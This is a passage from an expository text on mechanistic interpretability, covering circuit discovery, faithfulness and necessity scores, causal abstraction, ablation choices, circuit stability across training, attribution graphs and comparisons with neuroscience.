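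Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that acts directly on the output from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. It sends the replacement value only along chosen routes, such as the one from a head straight to the output, while the other heads still receive the original value. Working backwards from the output, the researchers found seven groups of heads.

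| Heads | Apparent function in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Pass information about each word to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition with help from the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Direct the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
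| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are ablated |

Each group's name is a hypothesis about what its heads do, and the researchers tested several of these hypotheses. The three name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever they attend to. The researchers checked this by simulating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

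The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) might steer the name movers away from the word "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. The researchers found that both signals matter, but position matters more. They then traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88 per cent of the fall in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8 per cent of that fall. This is good evidence about what the heads do, because the two explanations imply different results.

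The researchers were surprised to find backup name movers. When they ablated all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads took over, an example of self-repair.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference was then 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for this agreement between the circuit and the full model.

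The 87 per cent covers attention heads only. The researchers left the feed-forward layers intact and didn't explain what those layers contribute, although the model can't do the task at all without the ones after the first.

Another test checks completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. Their scores stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. But when they searched for the sets that would make the scores differ most, they found some for which the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original score. The circuit therefore leaves out heads that can matter a great deal when others are missing.

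The researchers also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it did much worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. The two circuits did similarly badly on the sets found by searching for disagreement. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes every relevant component.

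### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Barez and colleagues define two scores that researchers can calculate for any set of components:

necessity = 1 − (average score with the set ablated ÷ average score of the intact model)

sufficiency = average score with everything outside the set ablated ÷ average score of the intact model

In the invented examples below, the intact model has an average logit difference of 4.0.

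| Set of components | Score with the set ablated | Score with everything else ablated | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main circuit for the task | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One of two interchangeable circuits | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| An early layer that every later one relies on | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

An experimenter who ablated only the interchangeable circuit would conclude that it does almost nothing, but one who ablated only everything else would conclude that it produces nearly all of the behaviour. The early layer has the opposite pattern, because the model fails without it but needs much more than that layer. Barez and colleagues say that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

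Both scores depend on what zero means on the underlying performance measure. Suppose a researcher measures accuracy at choosing between two names, and ablating a circuit lowers it from 99 to 50 per cent. The model now does no better than guessing, but the formula gives a necessity of 1 − 50 ÷ 99, or about 0.49. The logit difference avoids this problem because it is zero when the model has no preference.

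A high necessity score, like other lesion results, needs to be compared with the scores of random sets of the same size. Barez and colleagues also recommend measuring specificity, the share of the total effect that falls on the target task. If an ablation lowers the target score by 3 points and the scores on two control tasks by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3 ÷ (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75.

### Causal abstraction

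A set of components can be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour even if researchers are wrong about how those components work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's.

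Causal abstraction is a way to test the intermediate steps. Researchers write their hypothesis as a short program with variables and specify which activity in the network corresponds to each variable. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program and changing the corresponding activity in the network always have the same effect on the answer.

In the example about Mary and John, the program might have a variable for the position of the repeated name. Its value is "second", because "John" is the second name in the opening clause, and the program outputs the name in the other position, "Mary". In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", the value is "first". If researchers copy this value into the program while it is processing the sentence about Mary and John, the program will output "John". They then copy the corresponding activity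 from one run of the network into the other and see whether the network also switches to "John". This is an interchange intervention, and researchers summarise many of them as interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer ÷ all swaps

If the answers match after 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 0.90. That number can be misleading because some swaps shouldn't change the answer. If the repeated name is in the same position in both sentences for half of the pairs, swapping activity that has no effect would still give an accuracy of about 0.50, so swaps that should change the answer are more informative.

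### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

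The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical operations. In a second approach, the researchers started with two candidate programs and looked for activity in the network that matched each program's variables. Both programs fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they described different steps or placed the same steps in different parts of the network.

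The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match between a program and their activity, and none had only one circuit interpretation.

Some of these results are less worrying than they look, because the circuit test requires only sufficiency, and a network with spare capacity is likely to contain many subnetworks that can do a simple job. A necessity test would probably exclude some of them. When the researchers trained one network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, and a language model does far more than four things. However, many explanations also passed the interchange test, which is stricter than the circuit test.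 In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone. Nobody can list all the explanations for a large language model, but that doesn't justify assuming there is only one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is convenient. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. This reply works if the rival explanations agree about the inputs that matter. If they disagree about inputs that nobody has tested, researchers face the same underdetermination problem that led them to look inside the model. Looking for the simplest explanation didn't single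 one out in these experiments.

These results weaken one argument for the requirement view, which is that evidence about mechanisms can settle questions that behavioural evidence leaves open. Evidence about mechanisms can rule out many explanations that fit a model's answers, but researchers still have to show that it rules out those that would change their conclusion if true.

### How the ablation changes the score

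Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent for their circuit. Miller and colleagues evaluated the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and a score above 100 per cent means that it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

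Several choices of method affected the result. Replacing activity with values from one other sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. Scores were higher when the researchers ablated connections between components instead of whole components. This is a problem for the original explanation because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, and when Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100 per cent. They also reviewed seven earlier papers on locating behaviour inside models, and no two had used the same method.

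Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In the invented example below, the circuit is tested on two sentences.

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100 per cent, while dividing first gives 137.5 per cent. Neither figure shows that the circuit matches the model poorly on both sentences.

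The real circuit's scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Those extremes probably come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero. But the middle half of the scores was also widely spread, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues don't think that one ablation method is always right. They illustrate this with Tracr models, tiny transformers whose true algorithm is known because researchers compile them from a written program. In one model, a connection carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the model, whereas copying in its value from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first method but not under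 the second. Three automatic search methods appeared to miss parts of the known circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers matched the type of ablation.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what researchers test. In GPT-2 small, setting activity to zero would also test the mechanism that makes the model predict a name as the next word. Replacing activity with its average over sentences with other names leaves that mechanism in place and tests only how the model selects between names. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which of these they are testing.

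### Whether repeated analyses find the same circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Researchers now often use automatic searches, which score every connection in a model and keep the most important ones. Calculating the scores exactly takes about two runs of the model per connection and prompt, so a model with 30,000 connections would need 60 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, estimates each score from how sensitive the output is to a small change in the connection.

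Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of connections in both circuits ÷ number of connections in either circuit

They ran searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, using the indirect-object task and two others. When they drew new random samples from the same prompts, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which is the overlap between two circuits of 100 connections each that share about 72. When they paraphrased the prompts, the overlap was about 0.80. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference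 circuit was only 0.09, although the outputs of both circuits differed from the full model's about equally often.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when calculated exactly on GPT-2 small, the effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the faster estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

Some of these circuits were also poor explanations of the model's behaviour. After random resampling, circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 44 per cent of inputs. In the comparison of settings for the indirect-object task, every circuit disagreed on at least 69 per cent. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is a reason to distrust the search, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core might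 exist within the changing circuits, since their measure gives important and marginal connections equal weight.

Other researchers have reported better results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method whose circuits are about as faithful as those of an established method and overlap at least as much when the data are resampled. The paper also reports that models use distinct circuits for different sentence templates. If so, a search that mixes templates will return a different blend each time, and researchers should analyse each template separately. *Certified Circuits* (2026) studied image classifiers and found that circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.97 across 100 image categories. That is well above the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose, but their threshold is for resampled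 data, and changing the seed may be an easier test.

Stability alone doesn't make a circuit correct, because a search that always returned the same irrelevant connections would have perfect overlap. Another check is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do with altered inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They turned the opening clause into a separate sentence and added another after it, such as "Mary had a good day". The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence itself wasn't the cause.

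This is some of the best evidence for the circuit, because the explanation predicted a specific failure and the control worked as expected. But Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover.

### From causal relevance to organisation

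Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether it matters) from its causal role (what it does). They add a third element, the mechanism's organisation, which is how the roles depend on one another. Researchers need evidence for all three before they can say how a behaviour comes about.

Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an experiment by Li and others (2016) on mice that were preparing to move. Activity in a region on each side of the brain predicted the coming movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently or depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone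 could have shown.

Typical findings about networks support claims of different strength:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the repeated name from a layer | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablating certain neurons lowers scores on language tasks | Causal relevance | What the neurons compute |
| An automatic search returns a set of high-scoring connections | Causal relevance of many parts | What each part does, and why they are connected |
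| Name movers copy the name they attend to | Causal role | What directs their attention |
| S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers, using positions from earlier heads | Part of the organisation | The work of the feed-forward layers |

The result of an automatic search is not itself evidence of organisation, though it can look like a complete wiring diagram. There is more evidence of organisation in the indirect-object circuit because Wang and colleagues tested what several of the heads do and how they affect each other. But they left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

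The roles in a circuit and how they are organised may also be more stable than the components that fill them. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components changed. If that holds more widely, two lists of connections that overlap little could still fit the same higher-level explanation.

### Attribution graphs

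Newer methods describe a model's computation in terms of learned features, because the function of a whole attention head or feed-forward layer is often hard to put into words. Barez and colleagues describe one of these methods, Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and others introduced in 2025. It uses transcoders, which are additional networks that learn to imitate a model's feed-forward layers with features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers substitute the transcoders for the feed-forward layers and run this replacement model on a prompt. They then calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to later features and to the output:

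contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

The result is an attribution graph, a map of the features that led to one answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the graph might connect a feature for Dallas to a feature for Texas, and the Texas feature to the answer "Austin".

A circuit like Wang's describes a whole task, and finding one requires comparison sentences. Researchers can build an attribution graph for a single prompt without comparison sentences, so they can use it on questions that don't fit a template. Wang and colleagues studied attention and left the feed-forward layers unexplained, while Circuit Tracer breaks down the feed-forward layers but holds attention patterns fixed and so doesn't explain them. On the sentence about Mary and John, Circuit Tracer could show that information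 about "Mary" reached the output, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary", which is most of what Wang's circuit explains.

The replacement model also only approximates the original model, so a graph may include steps the original doesn't take or miss some that it does. Researchers can check the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

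### Labour, access and longer outputs

An attribution graph can have so many features and connections that people have to prune and group them before they can read it. *ADAG* (2026) automates part of this work by having language models write descriptions of groups of components. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and some analyses were repeated on a model with 32 billion.

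Evaluators would naturally test an automatic analyst on a known circuit, but an analyst built on a language model might recall the circuit from its training data instead of discovering it, just as a model can recall the answer to a benchmark question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads. GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, although most of Wang's group was at Redwood Research.

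These methods require a model's weights and can explain only short stretches of text. The indirect-object circuit explains how a model chooses between two names when it predicts one token, and an attribution graph usually explains one token too. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token in the chain becomes part of the input for later tokens.

Since 2025, researchers have begun to extend attribution graphs to such text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. *GraphGhost* (2025) merges the graphs of many tokens across a chain, and gives an example from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.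 The merged graph records which parts depend on which, but not how strongly.

These methods make longer texts manageable by leaving things out, and errors in the individual graphs may carry over into the combined graph. *GraphGhost* presents its first analysis of reasoning as a toy example, not a conclusive answer.

Another approach studies how parts of the text depend on each other. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a chain of thought into units and estimates how much the probability of each unit depends on the earlier ones. By default, it does this by leaving out one unit at a time. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, its estimates matched the models' behaviour more closely than those of alternative methods. The method can identify which steps influenced an answer, but not which network components produced that influence, so it doesn't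 provide mechanistic evidence in the strict sense.

Agents are even harder to analyse. An agent fixing a bug may read files, run a test, and change its plan when the test fails. A graph of one token could help explain why the agent chose a particular command, but the outcome also depends on what the command returned and what the agent did afterwards. To explain the whole episode, researchers would have to connect analyses of many decisions, and the methods for reasoning text address only part of that problem.

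## Why a model has no fixed anatomy

Neuroscientists can combine findings from different people because human brains have roughly the same layout. When Broca found damage in his patient's left frontal lobe, other doctors knew where to look in their own patients, so they could build a theory from single cases. The layout varies somewhat, so researchers often locate the language areas separately in each person, but they know where to start looking and can expect to find something there.

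In some small nervous systems, researchers can even match individual cells across animals. In the lobster, a few neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that drives stomach muscles. The circuit has one LP neuron and two PD neurons. A researcher can record from LP in one lobster, silence it in another, and treat both results as findings about the same cell.

### Same cells, different settings

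Animals with the same circuit layout may differ in how much each part contributes. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this with a simplified simulation of the lobster circuit, using three model neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴).

They then compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as how long each burst of activity lasted. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons, and most connections varied over the full range of strengths. But the connection from LP to the PY neurons, a third type, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

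The simulation shows which settings could produce the rhythm, but not which ones lobsters have. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulated circuits is an adequate way to find out. However, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* cites many studies in which different combinations of settings produced similar activity. It adds that a disturbance can expose differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical. For instance, researchers can inject a current and learn about the strength of the connections from how the rhythm's timing shifts.

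So a researcher can use the lobster's anatomy to decide which cell to examine, but not to work out how much that cell matters in a particular animal. Neural networks have no fixed anatomy to guide even the choice of which component to examine.

### Why a head's number means little

Two transformers of the same design have the same number of layers, heads and weights, but head 9 in layer 10 of one need not match head 9 in layer 10 of the other. The heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 9 within a layer would therefore leave the model's answers unchanged. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 equivalent orders. The units in a feed-forward layer can also be reordered without changing the model's answers.

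Training begins with random weights, and nothing in the design makes one head better suited than its neighbours to a particular job. If a developer retrains the model from new random weights, a different head may do that job, or several heads may share it.

A head's depth is a better guide to what it does than its number, because a component can use only what earlier layers have supplied. The symptoms in Roll's lesion experiments also varied with the depth of the damage. A researcher might expect a certain kind of head in the second half of a new model, but would still have to test many heads to find it.

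### The Clock and the Pizza

Two training runs could also produce different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. A clock does the same with 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

The researchers describe two algorithms, both of which begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

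The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 2 for 1 and 3, and in the direction of 8 for 7 and 9. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock face, and both halfway points are on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross.

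The two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* a different score:

Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle between successive numbers. The Clock score of the correct answer is always 1, but its Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a clock face, where *w* is 30 degrees, the correct answer has a Pizza score of 1 if the numbers are equal, 0.5 if they are four hours apart, and 0 if they are six hours apart.

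Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithm. They took a network with constant attention, which can't adjust how much weight it gives each input, and restricted it to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The full network makes up for its weakness on opposite numbers by using several circles with different spacings. It was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

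Networks with ordinary attention looked more like the Clock, and altering the strength of attention or the width of the network could change which of the two algorithms it learned. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left detailed analysis of the rest for later work.

An accuracy benchmark can't distinguish these networks because they all score 100 per cent. This hardly matters for a claim about ability, since an evaluator can ask all 3,481 possible questions. It matters more for anyone who hopes to analyse one network and apply the explanation to another with the same score.

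### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the networks learn different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one with the most combined support from all the circles.

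Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded two of Zhong's own networks, one of each supposed type, and examined groups of units that respond to the same circle. In both, the activity of such a group formed a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that, on their measures, those with constant attention were nearly indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention.

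A network with a different design, which received the two numbers side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same class of solution because the disc is a flattened torus. Someone predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong might prefer to classify the two separately. Whether two networks share an algorithm thus depends partly on how detailed the description is.

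The two critical papers come from largely the same group, so neither independently confirms the other, and both cover only modular addition. But experts can disagree about whether even two small, publicly available networks contain one algorithm or two, so claims that large language models solve a task in the same way need to specify the level of description.

### Algorithms that outlast their components

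There is some evidence that a language model's algorithm is more stable than the components that carry it out. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, in the Pythia models. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model at different points in training.

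The heads sometimes changed function. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as the days of the week, lost this function towards the end of training, as a head in a later layer became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

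To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, the researchers measured how much of each step the expected heads accounted for:

share = effect of ablating the expected heads ÷ effect of ablating all components that could influence that step

In an invented example, ablating everything that feeds into the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, so the S-inhibition heads' share of the effect is 60 per cent. In the actual models, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, and they didn't change dramatically when individual heads changed function.

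The same broad algorithm appeared in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Wang and colleagues found that heads that suppress a repeated word lowered the correct name's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia these heads mostly suppressed the wrong name, which helped the model. A researcher who correctly identified these heads in Pythia would still have been wrong about their effect if they assumed it was the same in every model.

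These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to apply an old analysis to a new model, but they come from one family of models trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm for only one task, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. They also counted only heads that already behaved like one of the expected types, so their measures could confirm that the known algorithm was still present but might miss a new one developing beside it.

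They also did not study fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Fine-tuning changes the weights that researchers have analysed, sometimes only slightly. The Pythia results suggest that the algorithm might remain after such a change, but researchers have to test that on the fine-tuned model.

Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern for sparse autoencoders. When researchers train several of them independently, individual features may differ, but the subspaces they occupy, meaning the sets of directions they cover together, can be reproduced. Hu and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis under different conditions to find out which level of description stays the same, which might be a component, a group of components or the whole algorithm.

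### Reusing components for other tasks

A component may also do the same job in several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo and others, 2023) contrasts general components, such as induction heads, with specialised ones, such as neurons that detect French. It compares indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects, and gives evidence from interventions that the two tasks share some computational steps.

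*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a related experiment by Nainani and others, who changed the wording of the indirect-object prompts. The model reused the known circuit but added connections from the input. The 2026 paper also tested whether attention heads chosen on symbolic problems affected a model's answers to problems in ordinary language. The results supported partial reuse, but both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might help the model produce that answer rather than weigh the evidence. The paper advises against assuming either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

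If reuse is common, researchers can treat induction heads and name movers somewhat like cell types in neuroscience. They can identify an induction head in a new model by giving every head a standard test, whatever its position. This is faster than analysing each model from scratch, but it finds only the types that researchers already know.

Mixture-of-experts models make the search harder. In these models, a layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Rewording a prompt may send its tokens to different experts. Ablating an expert that the router didn't select won't change the output, although that expert may be important for other inputs. An analysis therefore has to record which experts were active and cover enough kinds of input to include the others. The Pythia models use all their feed-forward layers on every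 token, so they can't show how stable algorithms are in a mixture of experts.

### Other differences between brains and networks

Networks are easier to study than brains in some ways, because researchers can record every internal value, undo lesions, and make exact copies. Neuroscientists who compare a treated animal with an untreated one have to account for other differences between the animals, often by averaging over many animals or comparing each one with itself at an earlier time. Researchers can give two copies of a model the same prompt, change one component in one copy, and attribute any difference in the computation to that change, as long as they control the randomness in text generation.

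Being able to copy a model exactly also partly makes up for its lack of a fixed anatomy. Neurologists need a shared layout to apply findings from one patient to another, because every patient has a different brain. If a million people use copies of the same model, a finding about one copy's weights is true of all of them.

Researchers can even repeat a model's development under different conditions, which they couldn't do with a child. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, suggest changing the training data, its order or the model's design to find out what causes an ability to develop.

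In other respects, networks are harder to interpret than brains. Biologists can get clues about an organ's function from its evolutionary history and its counterparts in related species. Researchers knew that the lobster's rhythm moved stomach muscles before they worked out how the circuit produced it. Attention heads have no evolutionary history, and training a model to predict the next token doesn't indicate what any one head should do. The copies saved during training provide a history of sorts, and Tigges and colleagues saw name movers appear at about the time the models learned the indirect-object task. Such observations help researchers form hypotheses, which they still have to test.

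Shah and colleagues point out that layers and attention heads don't correspond neatly to psychological concepts such as working memory. Models also learn mostly from fixed collections of text, whereas children learn by interacting with people and objects. So a function that psychologists identified in people is a less reliable guide to what researchers will find in a model, even when the two behave alike.

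An agent's behaviour also depends on things outside the network, including its tools, its stored notes, and its scaffolding, the software that controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. Suppose the hospital adds software that summarises each referral letter before the symptom model reads it. If the summaries leave out chest pain, the system will misfile urgent cases even though the model's weights and circuits have not changed. Doctors also rely on tools and instructions, but nobody can replace all of those overnight in every hospital. Researchers who study only the network will miss such failures, and so will evaluators who test it without its usual software.

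### What to recheck in a new version

How much of an earlier analysis remains useful depends on what the developer has changed.

| Change | What the earlier analysis still provides | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of the same system | All its findings | Nothing new |
| New tools, instructions or scaffolding | The locations and functions of components on the inputs studied | Whether the model now receives different kinds of input, and how the whole system behaves |
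| Further training | A hypothesis about the algorithm | Which components now carry it out, and what happens when researchers ablate them |
| Retraining from a new random start | A list of component types to look for | Where they are, and whether they form the same algorithm |
| A new design | Perhaps the general procedure | Everything, including whether the research methods suit the design |

Evaluators also have to rerun a benchmark after any of these changes except the addition of more copies, but this is much simpler than repeating a mechanistic analysis. The questions and scoring don't refer to the model's internals, so they work on any version that can read the questions. The main complication is that the new version may have been trained on the questions. For a mechanistic analysis, researchers first have to find the components again. They may also need to retrain their probes and sparse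 autoencoders, which they fitted to the old model's activity.

In the Pythia study, Tigges and colleagues ran behavioural tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, but left out the two largest when they searched for circuits because the search took too much computation. For the larger models they did analyse, they checked the algorithm at only about a third of the saved copies. But once they had defined the checks, they could apply them to other copies without working out the circuit again. Developers could use similar checks on new versions, at least for well-understood behaviours.

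Rerunning the benchmark alone won't show that an old analysis is out of date. When head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia stopped acting as a name mover, the model's score on the task did not reveal the change. If a developer had been monitoring that head, the monitor would have stopped working while the model kept answering correctly. Anyone who holds the requirement view therefore has to ask for new mechanistic evidence whenever the weights change, even if every benchmark score stays the same.

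## Benchmarked abilities examined from the inside

Repeating a mechanistic analysis for every new version of a model is worthwhile only if the results can change what people conclude from the model's benchmark scores. Researchers have looked inside models to study several abilities that benchmarks are supposed to measure, including arithmetic, understanding other people's beliefs, and abstract reasoning.

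### Profiling a benchmark by ablation

A benchmark's label, such as "mathematics" or "commonsense", normally comes from its designers. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to check such labels by ablation. They defined ten abilities, drawing on a psychological theory of human intelligence, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then did the following for each ability:

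1. Train the model on the ability's questions to measure how sensitive its error is to each weight, then discard the retrained model.
2. Score every weight in the feed-forward layers by multiplying this sensitivity by the weight's value and ignoring the sign.
3. Return to the original model and set the top-scoring 1.024 per cent of these weights to zero.
4. Run the original and ablated models on ten common benchmarks.

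They summarised each loss as an impact score:

impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For example, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters answered 77.1 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20 per cent. Ablating the weights for inductive reasoning had an impact of 0.064, which means the model lost about 6 per cent of its 57.1-point advantage over guessing, or 3.6 points.

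The main results are for this model, but the researchers repeated key analyses on seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. The table gives some of the scores for GSM8K, LogiQA (logic problems), NQ-Open (factual questions) and HumanEval (programming).

| Ablated weights | GSM8K | LogiQA | NQ-Open | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.070 | 0.227 |
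| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.086 | 0.266 |
| Relationships between people or things | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.078 | 0.328 |
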